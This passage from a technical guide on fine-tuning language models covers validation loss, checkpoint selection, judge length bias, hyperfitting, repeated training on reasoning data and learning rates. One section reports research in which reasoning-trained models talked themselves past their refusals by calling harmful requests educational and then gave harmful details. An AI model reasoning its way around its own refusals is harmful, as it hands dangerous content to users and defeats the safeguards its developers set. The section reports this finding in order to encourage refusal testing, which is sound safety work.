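| Loss from these tokens | 7 × 0.511 = 3.58 | 9 × 0.010 = 0.09 |
| Loss from the other tokens | 3 × 1.204 = 3.61 | 1 × 11.513 = 11.51 |
| Average loss per token | 0.72 | 1.16 |

The later model gets two more tokens right, but its loss is 61% higher. One token accounts for nearly all of that loss. Raising a correct token's probability from 0.6 to 0.99 lowers its loss by only half a nat, but the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

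Repeated training on a small dataset encourages overconfidence. Once the model's top choices match the training responses, it can lower the training loss further only by pushing their probabilities closer to 1. It may then become just as confident on new prompts, where it is sometimes wrong.

Developers can test how much of a rise in loss comes from confidence by dividing the model's raw token scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident but does not change its top choice. In the example, if all of the remaining probability at each position belongs to one other token, a temperature of 4 lowers the later model's loss from 1.16 to 0.54, which is below the early model's 0.72.

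A developer could find the temperature that minimises each checkpoint's validation loss, then compare the checkpoints' losses at those temperatures. If the adjusted loss keeps falling while the ordinary loss rises, the model is probably still improving at predicting the reference responses.

Confident mistakes matter more on some tokens than on others. An answer is just as good if the model prefers "often" where the reference has "usually", but a mistake in the dose of a medicine makes the answer wrong, and generating the answer several times will probably repeat the error. A rise in validation loss can therefore reveal a real problem for developers who use the model's probabilities to decide when to trust it, even if most answers have improved.

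The other part of the explanation is teacher forcing, in which the model always continues the reference text. *RLSR* (2025) argues that training this way limits how well a model can explore and generalise on its own. Validation loss is computed the same way, so it never scores the model's own wording.

For example, the reference response to a question about a refund might begin "Refunds take five days", while the model would begin "You should receive your money within five days". Both are good answers. But validation loss measures how well the model predicts the words after "Refunds take", an opening the model would not have written, and does not measure what it would have written after "You should".

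Rare mistakes also strongly affect the quality of generated answers. If each token has a 0.5% chance of ruining the answer, a 200-token answer has a 37% chance of avoiding such a mistake ($0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$). If the risk falls to 0.2% per token, that chance rises to 67%. Training that makes the model more confident can reduce these mistakes, because the model is less likely to sample an improbable token. This could nearly double the number of good answers while barely changing the average loss.

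But more confidence alone cannot explain the results with agents. Ferraz and colleagues always used the model's most probable token, so its behaviour could change only if a different token ranked first. The extra epochs must have improved the top-ranked token in at least some situations. Some researchers go further and deliberately train for many passes on a small dataset, as in hyperfitting and some work on long reasoning.

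### Choosing a checkpoint by its answers

Where loss is a poor guide to when to stop, the developer can choose by generation quality instead, in six steps:

1. Set aside one group of prompts for choosing a checkpoint and another for the final test.
2. Use validation loss to choose the learning rate and batch size in short runs.
3. Train for longer with these settings, and save a checkpoint after each epoch.
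4. Generate answers from each checkpoint with the settings that the finished product will use.
5. Score the answers with a program if the task allows it. Otherwise, have people or a judge model compare them with a fixed set of reference answers.
6. Test the same checkpoints on prompts unlike the demonstrations, and reject any that have lost too much general ability.

Comparing checkpoints by their answers takes more work than measuring the loss, but it is practical for a small project. Kaur and colleagues compared 15 checkpoints on 100 prompts each, which took 1,500 calls to the judge model, just under twice as many as one test on AlpacaEval. They trained a model with 7 billion weights for 15 epochs on 1,000 examples in about 15 minutes, using four H100 processors. Reading the answers by hand is slower. Choosing among six checkpoints with 50 prompts, roughly the choice that Zhou and colleagues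 faced, means reading 300 answers.

#### Bias towards long answers

Judge models tend to prefer longer answers, which can reverse the result of a comparison. Kaur and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, with new responses from GPT-4-Turbo. When they used the examples with the longest responses, the model won 35.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. When they chose examples at random, it won 20.9%. After AlpacaEval's results were corrected for length, the model trained on long responses won 19.6% and the other won 23.5%.

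The same bias can affect the choice of checkpoint. If a model learns to pad its answers as training continues, an uncorrected judge may score later epochs higher because of the padding. At epoch 11 of the 15-epoch run, the win rate on the held-out examples was 82.3% before correcting for length and 52.8% after. A developer should therefore use a length-controlled score, or at least track average answer length at each checkpoint.

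Judges may also reward layout. Zhou and colleagues gave ChatGPT a six-point scale whose highest mark requires a clear structure with headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so part of an improvement on such a scale may come from formatting. A developer who wants short, plain answers needs to give the judge different instructions.

#### Noise when choosing the best of many

The checkpoint with the highest score, like the one with the lowest validation loss, may have come out best by chance. With 100 prompts and a win rate of about 45%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. The more checkpoints the developer compares, the more the best score is likely to overstate that checkpoint's quality. If the checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 0.8 standard errors too high with three checkpoints, 1.5 with nine and 1.7 with fifteen.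 Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces the problem, as it does with validation loss.

The results of Kaur and colleagues show the effect. The nine checkpoints from epoch 7 to epoch 15 had an average win rate of 44.3% on the held-out examples, and the chosen checkpoint scored 52.8%. On AlpacaEval, the same nine averaged 29.7% and the chosen one scored 29.8%, so its lead had disappeared. The correlation between the two win rates across the nine checkpoints was only about 0.1.

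The 100 held-out examples were therefore enough to show that epoch 7 was much better than epoch 2, but too few to identify the best later checkpoint. In this run, almost any checkpoint after epoch 6 would have been about as good as the one they chose.

Averaging neighbouring scores makes the choice of checkpoint less sensitive to luck. For each epoch, the developer can average its score with those of the epochs before and after it, then apply the same rule as for validation loss, choosing the earliest epoch whose mean is within one standard error of the best. In this run, the standard error for a mean of three scores was 2.9 points, and the rule would have chosen epoch 8. That checkpoint had a 30.1% win rate on AlpacaEval after three fewer epochs of training, although one run cannot show that the rule works in general.

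#### Stopping when the model has learned to answer

*Becoming self-instruct* (AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that needs fewer resources, the Instruction Following Score. It tests whether the model responds to an instruction or continues the text, as a base model often does. For example, given the fragment "What if", a base model might complete the question, whereas a model trained to follow instructions should point out that the question is incomplete.

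The test has 7,340 instructions, of which about half are fragments. A small classifier labels each response as an answer or a continuation, and the score is the share of answers:

$$\text{IFS} = \frac{\text{responses classified as answers}}{\text{all responses}}$$

AlShikh and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights and a larger model with 13 billion on a dataset of about 410,000 examples. The smaller model scored 0.34 before fine-tuning, and both models' scores levelled off at 0.9 to 0.95 after only 8,000 examples. AlShikh and colleagues suggest stopping around this point, because the model has learned to answer and further training may change it in other ways. In their experiment, its tendency to reply neutrally to questions about preferences, such as whether cats or dogs are better pets, changed fastest as the score levelled off.

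The score is useful for checking whether a base model has learned the answer format, but it does not measure the quality of the answers, since a wrong answer counts as much as a correct one. It also has little room to improve once the model has learned the format. The classifier recognised only 92.5% of real answers in validation, so even a model that always answered might score only about 0.93. The levelling off may therefore partly reflect the limits of the classifier.

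The score is of little help when the starting model already follows instructions. GPT-4 scored 0.88 without further training. A developer teaching such a model a house style would see almost no change in the score, however well or badly the fine-tuning went.

#### Testing general ability at the same time

Judging answers on the target task does not detect forgetting, and neither does validation loss. When Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on the support task, the judged scores gave no reason to prefer two epochs to eight, but the IFEval score fell by more than half.

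The damage is sometimes smaller. The Mistral model that Kaur and colleagues chose at epoch 11 scored 58.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 58.6% for the base model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score fell from 38.0% to 36.5%. Training instead on 4,000 examples from another version of their dataset lowered the GSM8K score to 31.8%. Kaur and colleagues used a much lower learning rate than O'Neill and colleagues. They also started from a base model, which had little ability to follow instructions and so less of it to lose.

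The developer cannot know in advance which case hers will resemble, so she has to test general ability at every checkpoint she is considering. The tests should cover whatever the finished product needs, such as following unfamiliar instructions or refusing harmful requests. It is best to set minimum scores before training, because an attractive result could later tempt her to lower them. With a minimum of 0.70 on IFEval, she would have accepted the support model's two-epoch checkpoint, which scored 0.73, and rejected the eight-epoch checkpoint, which scored 0.34.

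## Training many passes on a small set on purpose

Several teams have trained models far past the lowest validation loss, until the models could predict nearly every training token. These models wrote less repetitive text and solved more hard problems. This is the best evidence so far against early stopping, which is based on the idea that a model that has memorised its training set will do worse on anything new.

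### Hyperfitting

With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, base models often keep repeating the same sentence in long outputs. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, found that extreme overfitting largely stops this. They fine-tuned four language models for 20 epochs on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long. They used no weight decay and a learning rate of only 0.000001, to preserve what the models had learned in pretraining. The training loss still fell almost to zero.

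They then gave each model the first 32 tokens of 300 texts from Wikipedia, BBC News and fiction, and asked people to compare its 224-token continuation with the original. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the model's continuation or called it a tie. For the sampling column, they drew each token at random from the more probable ones.

| Model | Original, greedy | Original, sampling | Hyperfitted, greedy |
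|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek (7 billion) | 17.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 34.4% | – | 52.4% |

Hyperfitting raised the scores for greedy decoding by 17 to 29 points. But most developers would use sampling to avoid loops, and the gain over sampling was only 4 to 13 points. With shorter continuations of 96 tokens, DeepSeek and the smaller Llama did no better than they had with sampling.

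The smaller Llama's perplexity on the 300 texts rose from 13 to 103, an increase in loss of about 2 nats per token. The average probability it gave to its top choice for the next token rose from 48% to 74%, and it was often just as confident when the real text continued differently.

The models rarely reproduced their training data. Fewer than 2% of outputs shared a run of more than 10 tokens with it, although the longest was 40 tokens. Ratings barely changed when Carlsson and colleagues prevented the models from continuing any five-token sequence from the training set.

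These results show that a near-zero training loss does not by itself ruin a model's writing. They are weaker evidence about ordinary SFT, because the training data were plain stories rather than prompts with responses. Carlsson and colleagues also note that loops are less common in tasks such as translation and summarisation, so hyperfitting has less to fix there.

### More than a lower temperature

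A hyperfitted model's confident predictions resemble those of an ordinary model at a low temperature. To test whether the two are equivalent, Li, Ding and colleagues (*Beyond Temperature*, 2026) trained TinyLlama for 260 epochs on 2,000 samples. They compared it with the original model at a temperature of 0.59, where the two models had almost the same entropy (0.86 and 0.88 nats). Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability.

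Each model generated 30 sequences of 256 tokens. Distinct tokens made up 68% of the hyperfitted model's output but only 40% of the original's, the same as before the change in temperature. The rate of repeated token pairs was 14% for the hyperfitted model and 60% for the original.

The result of this control was predictable, because greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token and temperature does not change which token that is. The hyperfitted model's token choices are more informative. In a sample of 256 steps, 39% of them differed from the original model's top choice, and 13% were outside that model's top ten.

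Li and colleagues also gave the original model a fixed bonus for the 500 tokens that hyperfitting had promoted most. This damaged the output, which suggests that the tokens hyperfitting promotes vary with the context. Extra epochs can therefore change what a model writes as well as how confident it is, as the results with agents had implied. But a varied vocabulary doesn't necessarily make the writing good, and the main analysis covers only one small model.

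### Repeating long reasoning examples

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) tested heavy repetition with real demonstrations. Each response contained a long chain of thought, often thousands of tokens of working through the problem, before the answer.

The study fine-tuned three base models on sets of 200 to 51,200 demonstrations. Each run had at most 51,200 updates, with one demonstration per update, so it could make one pass over 51,200 demonstrations, 32 passes over 1,600, or 128 over 400. Every run completed its own learning-rate schedule.

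The table shows average accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The figures in brackets are token accuracy, the share of training tokens that the model ranks as most likely when given the correct preceding text.

| Epochs | Demonstrations | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% (75.7%) | 15.0% (76.6%) | 8.4% (76.6%) |
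| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% (84.1%) | 25.4% (84.2%) | 21.8% (88.5%) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% (92.2%) | 33.4% (91.6%) | 29.1% (96.1%) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% (98.0%) | 37.6% (97.7%) | 25.7% (99.9%) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% (100%) | 36.2% (100%) | 22.9% (100%) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% (100%) | 30.4% (100%) | 12.4% (100%) |

Olmo3-7B more than doubled its score with 1/32 of the data. Its validation loss rose substantially with more epochs, so a developer who selected runs by validation loss would have rejected the best ones.

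#### Answers that never end

Much of the gain came from models finishing their answers more often. The models could write up to 30,000 tokens, and a model still reasoning at that limit had given no answer to score. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers after one epoch and 89% after 32.

On GPQA, the model finished 244 of 792 answers after one epoch and got 105 right. After 16 epochs on 3,200 demonstrations, it finished 781 and got 317 right. Overall accuracy rose from 13% to 40%, but accuracy among finished answers fell from 43% to 41%.

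This doesn't prove the model learned only to stop. A model that finishes a third of its answers probably finishes the easier ones, so scoring 41% across nearly all the questions may reflect better reasoning too. Cutting off every model's reasoning at a fixed length and prompting it for an answer could separate the two effects.

It is unclear why repetition helps a model finish, and Kopiczko and colleagues leave the question open. Every run in the table trained on 51,200 endings, so the one-epoch model did not lack examples of how to stop. One possible reason, suggested by hyperfitting, is that training to near-zero loss makes loops rarer, and a model caught in a loop never reaches an ending.

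They suspect that repetition brings out abilities the model already has from pretraining. In one result consistent with this, Olmo3-7B scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA after 16 epochs of training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 37.3% and 23.4% after training on correct solutions. The model was probably learning how to work through a long problem rather than what the answers were.

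#### Stopping when the model has memorised the data

Kopiczko and colleagues propose using token accuracy to decide when to stop training, because the gains levelled off as it approached 100%. This reverses the rule that Slack and Al Moubayed tested, which ends training once the model begins to reproduce its training data. The token-accuracy rule is convenient for a small project because it needs neither a validation set nor generated answers.

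The two Qwen models, however, did best before token accuracy reached 100%. Qwen3-4B peaked at 8 epochs, when its token accuracy was 96%, and had lost 6 points by 32 epochs. Stopping at the first run above 96% would have given the best result for both Qwen models and come within half a point of the best for Olmo3-7B. But that threshold was chosen from these same results, so it needs testing on other models and data.

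Repetition may not be the only cause of the decline, because the runs with more epochs always used fewer demonstrations. Qwen3-4B scored 29.1% when trained on 6,400 demonstrations and 12.4% when trained on 400.

A model with token accuracy near 100% can also reproduce long stretches of its training responses when given the prompts. Developers whose demonstrations are private or copyrighted should not use this rule.

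#### Forgetting after many passes

To measure forgetting, Kopiczko and colleagues tested Olmo3-7B on MMLU. They compared training for many epochs on 200 demonstrations with training for one epoch on larger sets, using the same number of updates. Both lowered the MMLU score, but training for many epochs lowered it less.

This is reassuring about repetition compared with a long run on new data. But most developers with little data are choosing between two epochs and 32 on the same small set, and the result does not show that 32 cause no more forgetting. The MMLU test also compared the probabilities of the answer options rather than scoring text the model wrote, so it could not detect damage to instruction-following or refusals.

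### Scores that dip before they recover

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a wider range of abilities. They fine-tuned base models on about 20,000 maths problems with long chains of thought, then tested them on maths, coding, science, instruction-following, truthfulness and safety.

After one epoch, Qwen3-14B was much better at maths, but it had gained little in coding and science and got worse on IFEval. Over eight epochs, many of the scores outside maths fell at first, then recovered and passed those of the starting model. Answer length rose and then fell, and the longest answers tended to come with the lowest scores. Ren and colleagues conclude that some earlier reports of poor generalisation came from stopping training too soon.

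A developer who stops training at the first drop in general ability would miss any later recovery. If there is reason to expect a recovery, it is safer to finish the planned run and then apply the minimum scores to the checkpoints.

The recovery depended on the model and the data. Qwen3-1.7B gained little or got worse on every benchmark. InternLM2.5-20B improved at coding and science, but its IFEval score ended lower than it started (46.9% against 51.1%). When Ren and colleagues replaced the chains of thought with short human-written solutions of mixed quality, performance recovered little or not at all.

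They also compared repetition with new data, using 640 steps in every run. All the runs started from Qwen3-14B-Base.

| Training | Examples per step | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Coding | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| 20,000 examples, 1 epoch | 32 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 45.4% | 59.8% |
| 2,500 examples, 8 epochs | 32 | 61.7% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 63.4% |
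| 20,000 examples, 8 epochs | 256 | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |

Eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000 on all four measures, although the one-pass model did better on a test of hallucination. Eight passes over all 20,000 examples worked best, but that run processed eight times as many examples as either of the others. Instruction-following, as measured by IFEval, improved only with the larger set and fell slightly with the small one.

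#### A stress test of long training

To find out when long training becomes harmful, Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on the 20,000 examples with increasingly aggressive schedules:

| Epochs | Peak learning rate | Schedule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00005 | Cosine decay | Dip, then recovery |
| 16 | 0.00005 | Cosine decay | Most scores stable or still improving |
| 16 | 0.00005 | Constant | Late decline on some tasks outside maths |
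| 16 | 0.0001 | Constant | Broad decline, including in maths |

Scores on several benchmarks also dipped and recovered at a constant learning rate, so cosine decay does not explain the pattern. In the most aggressive run, answers grew longer again as scores fell, so a second rise in answer length could be an easily measured warning sign.

With cosine decay, 16 epochs did little harm, but the model was fairly large and had 20,000 examples. Qwen3-4B's performance declined in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments even with cosine decay, so this schedule may not protect a smaller model trained for 128 passes over 400 demonstrations.

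#### Better reasoning, weaker refusals

Training improved the models' reasoning but made them less safe. Ren and colleagues gave three models 300 harmful requests before and after training. The share of responses that GPT-4.1 rated as fully harmful rose substantially in all three, even though the training data contained only maths.

It rose much less when they trained on the same problems and final solutions without the chains of thought, so the maths itself is unlikely to be the main cause. Models trained with chains of thought often began with a warning, reasoned that the request might be for educational purposes, and then gave the harmful details.

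A phrase-matching program found this kind of reasoning in 67% of Qwen3-14B's responses, compared with 31% after training without chains of thought and 6% in the starting model. These figures may exaggerate the difference, because longer responses have more room for the suspicious phrases the program counts. The rise in harmful responses doesn't depend on that program.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, and treated its own refusal as one. If so, training until the model has fully learned the reasoning could make the problem worse, and token accuracy would not reveal it. Other kinds of fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so a developer should test refusals whatever the demonstrations contain.

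### How fair the comparisons are

Giving every run the same number of updates restricts a large dataset more than a small one. With 51,200 updates, a model can make 32 passes over 1,600 demonstrations but only one over 51,200. After that one pass, Olmo3-7B's top prediction matched only 76% of the training tokens, so it still had much to learn from them. The comparison shows that one pass was too few, but not that the smaller dataset was better, since the model never made a second pass over the larger one.

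Another experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues lets a developer with little data see the effect of changing the number of passes over the same dataset. They trained Olmo3-7B on maths solutions generated by Qwen3-8B, with budgets of 6,400 and 25,600 updates. The table gives average accuracy on the same three benchmarks as before.

| Demonstrations | With 6,400 updates | With 25,600 updates |
|---|---|---|
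| 800 | 25.4% (8 epochs) | 30.1% (32 epochs) |
| 1,600 | 22.1% (4 epochs) | 35.5% (16 epochs) |
| 3,200 | 17.3% (2 epochs) | 33.3% (8 epochs) |
| 6,400 | 10.6% (1 epoch) | 24.1% (4 epochs) |

Making four times as many passes over the same data raised accuracy by 5 to 16 points, so the benefit of repetition does not depend on keeping the budget fixed.

In the same experiment, new demonstrations helped most when the model made enough passes to learn from them. At 16 epochs, going from 400 demonstrations to 1,600 raised accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%. At one epoch, going from 6,400 to 25,600 raised it only from 10.6% to 13.3%.

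The quality of the solutions also mattered. With solutions from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the best average fell from 21.6% to 20.8% when the budget grew from 6,400 to 25,600 updates.

The choice of learning rate may also have biased the results. Kopiczko and colleagues tuned it for one epoch on 51,200 demonstrations, then used the same rate for every other run. This favours the one-epoch run, so it cannot explain why repetition did better, but it might explain some of the later decline. Qwen3-4B, which declined most, had a higher rate than the other two models (0.00003 against 0.00002), and a lower rate might have suited 128 epochs better.

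The greatest uncertainty is whether the results apply to instruction-tuned models. Kopiczko et al. and Ren et al. started from base models, which still have to learn to answer in a chat format and to finish their answers. An instruction-tuned model can usually do both already, so it has less to gain from repetition and more instruction-following ability to lose. In the short-answer runs by O'Neill et al., eight epochs more than halved the IFEval score of a model that had followed instructions well.

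The dip does seem to occur in instruction-tuned models. *Through the Valley* (2025), which Ren and colleagues discuss, found that such models wrote longer answers and became less accurate in maths after training on a limited amount of long reasoning data, but recovered with more data. That experiment varied the amount of data, not the number of passes, so it does not show whether repeating a small set would have the same effect.

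### What repetition cannot add

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a different result about repetition in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on model-written solutions to about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on 12 non-maths benchmarks covering science, planning and common sense. Their largest training set had about 138,000 solutions, eight per problem, some with wrong answers.

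They then trained for two, four or eight epochs on half, a quarter or an eighth of the solutions respectively, which kept the amount of computation about the same. General reasoning was worse than after one pass over the full set. Three epochs on the 39,623 correct solutions also gave worse general reasoning, although that run also left out the wrong solutions and processed 14% fewer examples.

Their explanation is that more solutions cover more ways of solving a problem. They had another model label the methods in each solution, such as case analysis or proof by contradiction, and found 138 methods, a few very common and many rare. In sets with more solutions per problem, more of the rare methods appeared often enough to count as covered, and models trained on those sets used the rare methods more often on new questions.

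To test whether the rare methods mattered, Hou and colleagues trained a model only on solutions that used the more common ones. Repeating these solutions could not have supplied examples of the rare methods. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the number of responses that used rare methods fell from 550 to 455, and the number of those that were correct fell from 108 to 40.

The benchmark averages may be unreliable, because Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds and some of the scores are implausibly low. After training on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would score about 10%. Many of its answers were probably in a form that the scoring program could not parse, so part of the apparent improvement in reasoning may come from better formatting.

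The two sets of results can both be right if the models still had different things to learn. After one pass, Olmo3-7B usually failed to finish its answers, and repetition fixed that. The smallest set that Hou and colleagues repeated had about 17,000 solutions, and one pass over a set that size already brought their model close to the reinforcement-learning model in maths. More passes could do little for a model that had already learned the format, but it could still learn other methods from new solutions.

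This suggests that a developer with 500 problems whose answers a program can check could have a capable model write eight different solutions to each problem. She could then train once on all 4,000 solutions instead of making eight passes over one solution per problem. The number of updates would be the same, but the training data would include several ways of reaching each answer. If she needs more passes after that, she can repeat the larger set.

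## The learning rate and how far the weights move

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, so two runs with the same data and number of updates but different learning rates can cause very different amounts of forgetting. Developers usually choose the rate that gives the best result on the target task. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a lower rate often preserves much more general ability with only slightly worse results on the target task, except when the model has a lot of new material to learn.

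### A limit on distance

Adam and its variant AdamW, the usual optimisers for fine-tuning, divide each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size. A step therefore moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, however large the gradient is. Leaving weight decay aside, the distance a weight can travel in $T$ steps has an approximate limit:

$$|w_T - w_0| \lesssim \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t$$

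With a constant rate $\eta$, the learning rates over $T$ steps add up to $\eta T$, and cosine decay to zero halves that sum. For example, training for three epochs on 1,000 demonstrations in batches of 10 takes 300 steps. At a constant rate of 0.00001, no weight can move much more than 0.003. A weight gets that far only if every step pushes it the same way. If the steps pointed in random directions, it would typically end up about $\sqrt{300} \approx 17$ step lengths from where it started, or 0.00017.

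In the quadratic example used to explain early stopping, the implied penalty depended only on the product of the learning rate and the number of steps. Lowering the rate therefore has much the same effect there as stopping early, and halving the rate while doubling the steps would change almost nothing. In a language model, halving the rate and doubling the steps does make a difference, because the size of the individual steps affects which solution training reaches.

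### The same loss with different amounts of forgetting

*Forgetting in Language Models* tests this by training every model to the same loss. The researchers pretrained models with 6 million weights on English until the loss reached 3.2 nats, then fine-tuned them at different rates until they reached 3.2 nats on Spanish. Models fine-tuned at lower rates forgot less English but needed more steps. Once the rate was low, a further cut to a tenth meant about ten times as many steps and brought no further benefit. (Replay weakened this trade-off, allowing high rates with much less forgetting.)

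The models were about a thousand times smaller than those most developers fine-tune, and a new language is a much bigger change than a house style. A developer with 500 demonstrations also has no new text for the extra steps, so she has to repeat the same examples and risk memorisation. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the direction of the effect, but not for which rate she should use or how much forgetting to expect.

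The effect is in the same direction in larger models. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* fine-tuned four base models with about a billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations about being helpful and harmless. The learning rate was held constant after a short warm-up, and training continued until the models overfitted. All the models lost some general ability, as measured on six tasks. At the same training loss, those trained at higher rates had lost more.

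The researchers also measured how far the models' internal representations had rotated during fine-tuning. At a given layer, they found the main directions in which the internal vectors vary, then computed the average angle between those directions before and after fine-tuning. At the same training loss, the angle was larger for higher learning rates, and most of the difference arose early in training.

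Their explanation is that the angle grows roughly in proportion to the size of a step, while the loss falls by less and less as the step gets longer. Suppose a step of size $s$ turns the representations by $s$ units and lowers the loss by $s - s^2/2$, and that every step meets the same curve. The table shows what it takes to lower the loss by 0.9:

| Step size | Fall in loss per step | Steps needed | Total turn |
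|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.0198 | 45 | 0.91 |

Cutting the step size from the largest value to the middle one nearly halves the turn. Cutting it again to the smallest takes nine times as many steps and reduces the turn by only another 9%, which resembles the diminishing returns in the Spanish experiment.

How far the weights themselves move seems to be a worse guide to forgetting. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, measured this distance in several ways and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. In one comparison, they trained Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, first with a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 128, then with a rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16. The first run took an eighth as many steps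 at five times the rate, so its weights could move at most about 63% as far. Yet its average score on five other tasks fell by 33 points, while the second run's rose slightly. The batch sizes also differed, so the rate may not explain the whole gap.

### Models pretrained for longer

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) presents evidence that longer pretraining can make a model worse after instruction tuning, even when it makes the base model better. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to progressive sensitivity, meaning that later changes to a model's weights do more damage the longer it has been pretrained.

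According to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, the sensitivity comes from sharpness, or how strongly the loss curves around the current weights. In the step-size example, doubling the curvature would double the $s^2$ term, so the same step would turn the representations just as far but reduce the loss less. A sharper starting model therefore behaves as if its fine-tuning learning rate were higher.

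The researchers estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights of pretraining checkpoints from five models and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. Sharpness increased as the pretraining learning rate fell. In two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, the learning rate stayed steady until it was lowered in the final phase of pretraining, and sharpness stayed flat until then. Forgetting after fine-tuning also increased abruptly for SmolLM3 checkpoints from that phase.

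The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Developers often also change the mix of pretraining text in the final phase, so the falling learning rate may not be the only cause.

Limited capacity could also contribute. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, a 6-million-weight model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight had so little spare capacity that it could learn Spanish only by losing English. But capacity should run out gradually, which does not fit the sudden change in SmolLM3. The same study found that a higher learning rate in pretraining led to less forgetting later, even among models with equal pretraining loss, as the sharpness explanation predicts.

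A learning rate that worked for one model may not be safe for a successor pretrained on far more text.

### The cost to the target task

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, measured how much a lower learning rate reduces performance on new examples of the target task, which comparisons at equal training loss do not show. They did this using 10,100 medical calculation problems and 49,000 examples of matching products to search queries. A rate of 0.000001 usually came close to larger rates on the target task and preserved more ability in mathematics, programming and instruction-following, but in some cases the target score was noticeably lower.

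They also derived an upper bound on the forgetting that accompanies a given improvement $\Delta$ on the target task:

$$\text{forgetting} \le k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the effective step size, which shrinks with the learning rate, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. The first term does not contain $\lambda$, so even a tiny learning rate does not guarantee that the model forgets nothing.

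Joshi and colleagues used smaller datasets in some experiments, including about 4,000 demonstrations of tool use. The table compares pairs of two-epoch runs by their change from the starting model, in percentage points. The lower learning rate was a fifth of the higher one in every row except IFEval on Llama-3.1-8B, where it was a tenth. The lower-rate runs also used smaller batches.

| Starting model and target task | Target, lower rate | Other abilities, lower rate | Target, higher rate | Other abilities, higher rate |
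|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | +25.1 | −1.4 | +26.1 | −10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +12.1 | +0.6 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +18.2 | −1.6 | +22.6 | −25.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +6.2 | −2.7 | +4.3 | −24.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +24.6 | −3.9 | +26.3 | −20.8 |

The lower rate lowered the target-task score by at most 4.4 points and gave a better score on MMLU. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a similar result. Cutting the rate from 0.00002 to 0.000005 raised the IFEval score after SFT from 54.4% to 68.9%, while scores on two years of AIME problems fell by less than a point.

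Other abilities declined much more with Joshi and colleagues' smallest dataset, 1,501 bar exam questions with explanations. Their best setting for Qwen2.5-7B raised the bar exam score by 23.3 points but lowered the average of nine other abilities by 9.9. When they allowed that average to drop by only two points, the best gain on the bar exam was 7.3.

One reason may be that two epochs on so few examples give only 188 steps at a batch size of 16, too few for the model to learn the task at a low rate. More epochs might help, but on a set of science questions, a third epoch at low rates brought only modest gains. It is unclear whether ten epochs would close the gap.

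The damage at high learning rates was also much easier to see in text the models wrote. At the highest rate, scores based on free-form answers fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. A developer who checks only multiple-choice benchmarks could miss most of the damage.

#### Learning new facts

Low learning rates also did poorly when the model had to learn facts it had never seen. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They then tested the models on held-out multiple-choice questions. They measured general ability as the average change, in points, on four benchmarks.

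| Training | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, general ability | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| SFT with a small rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
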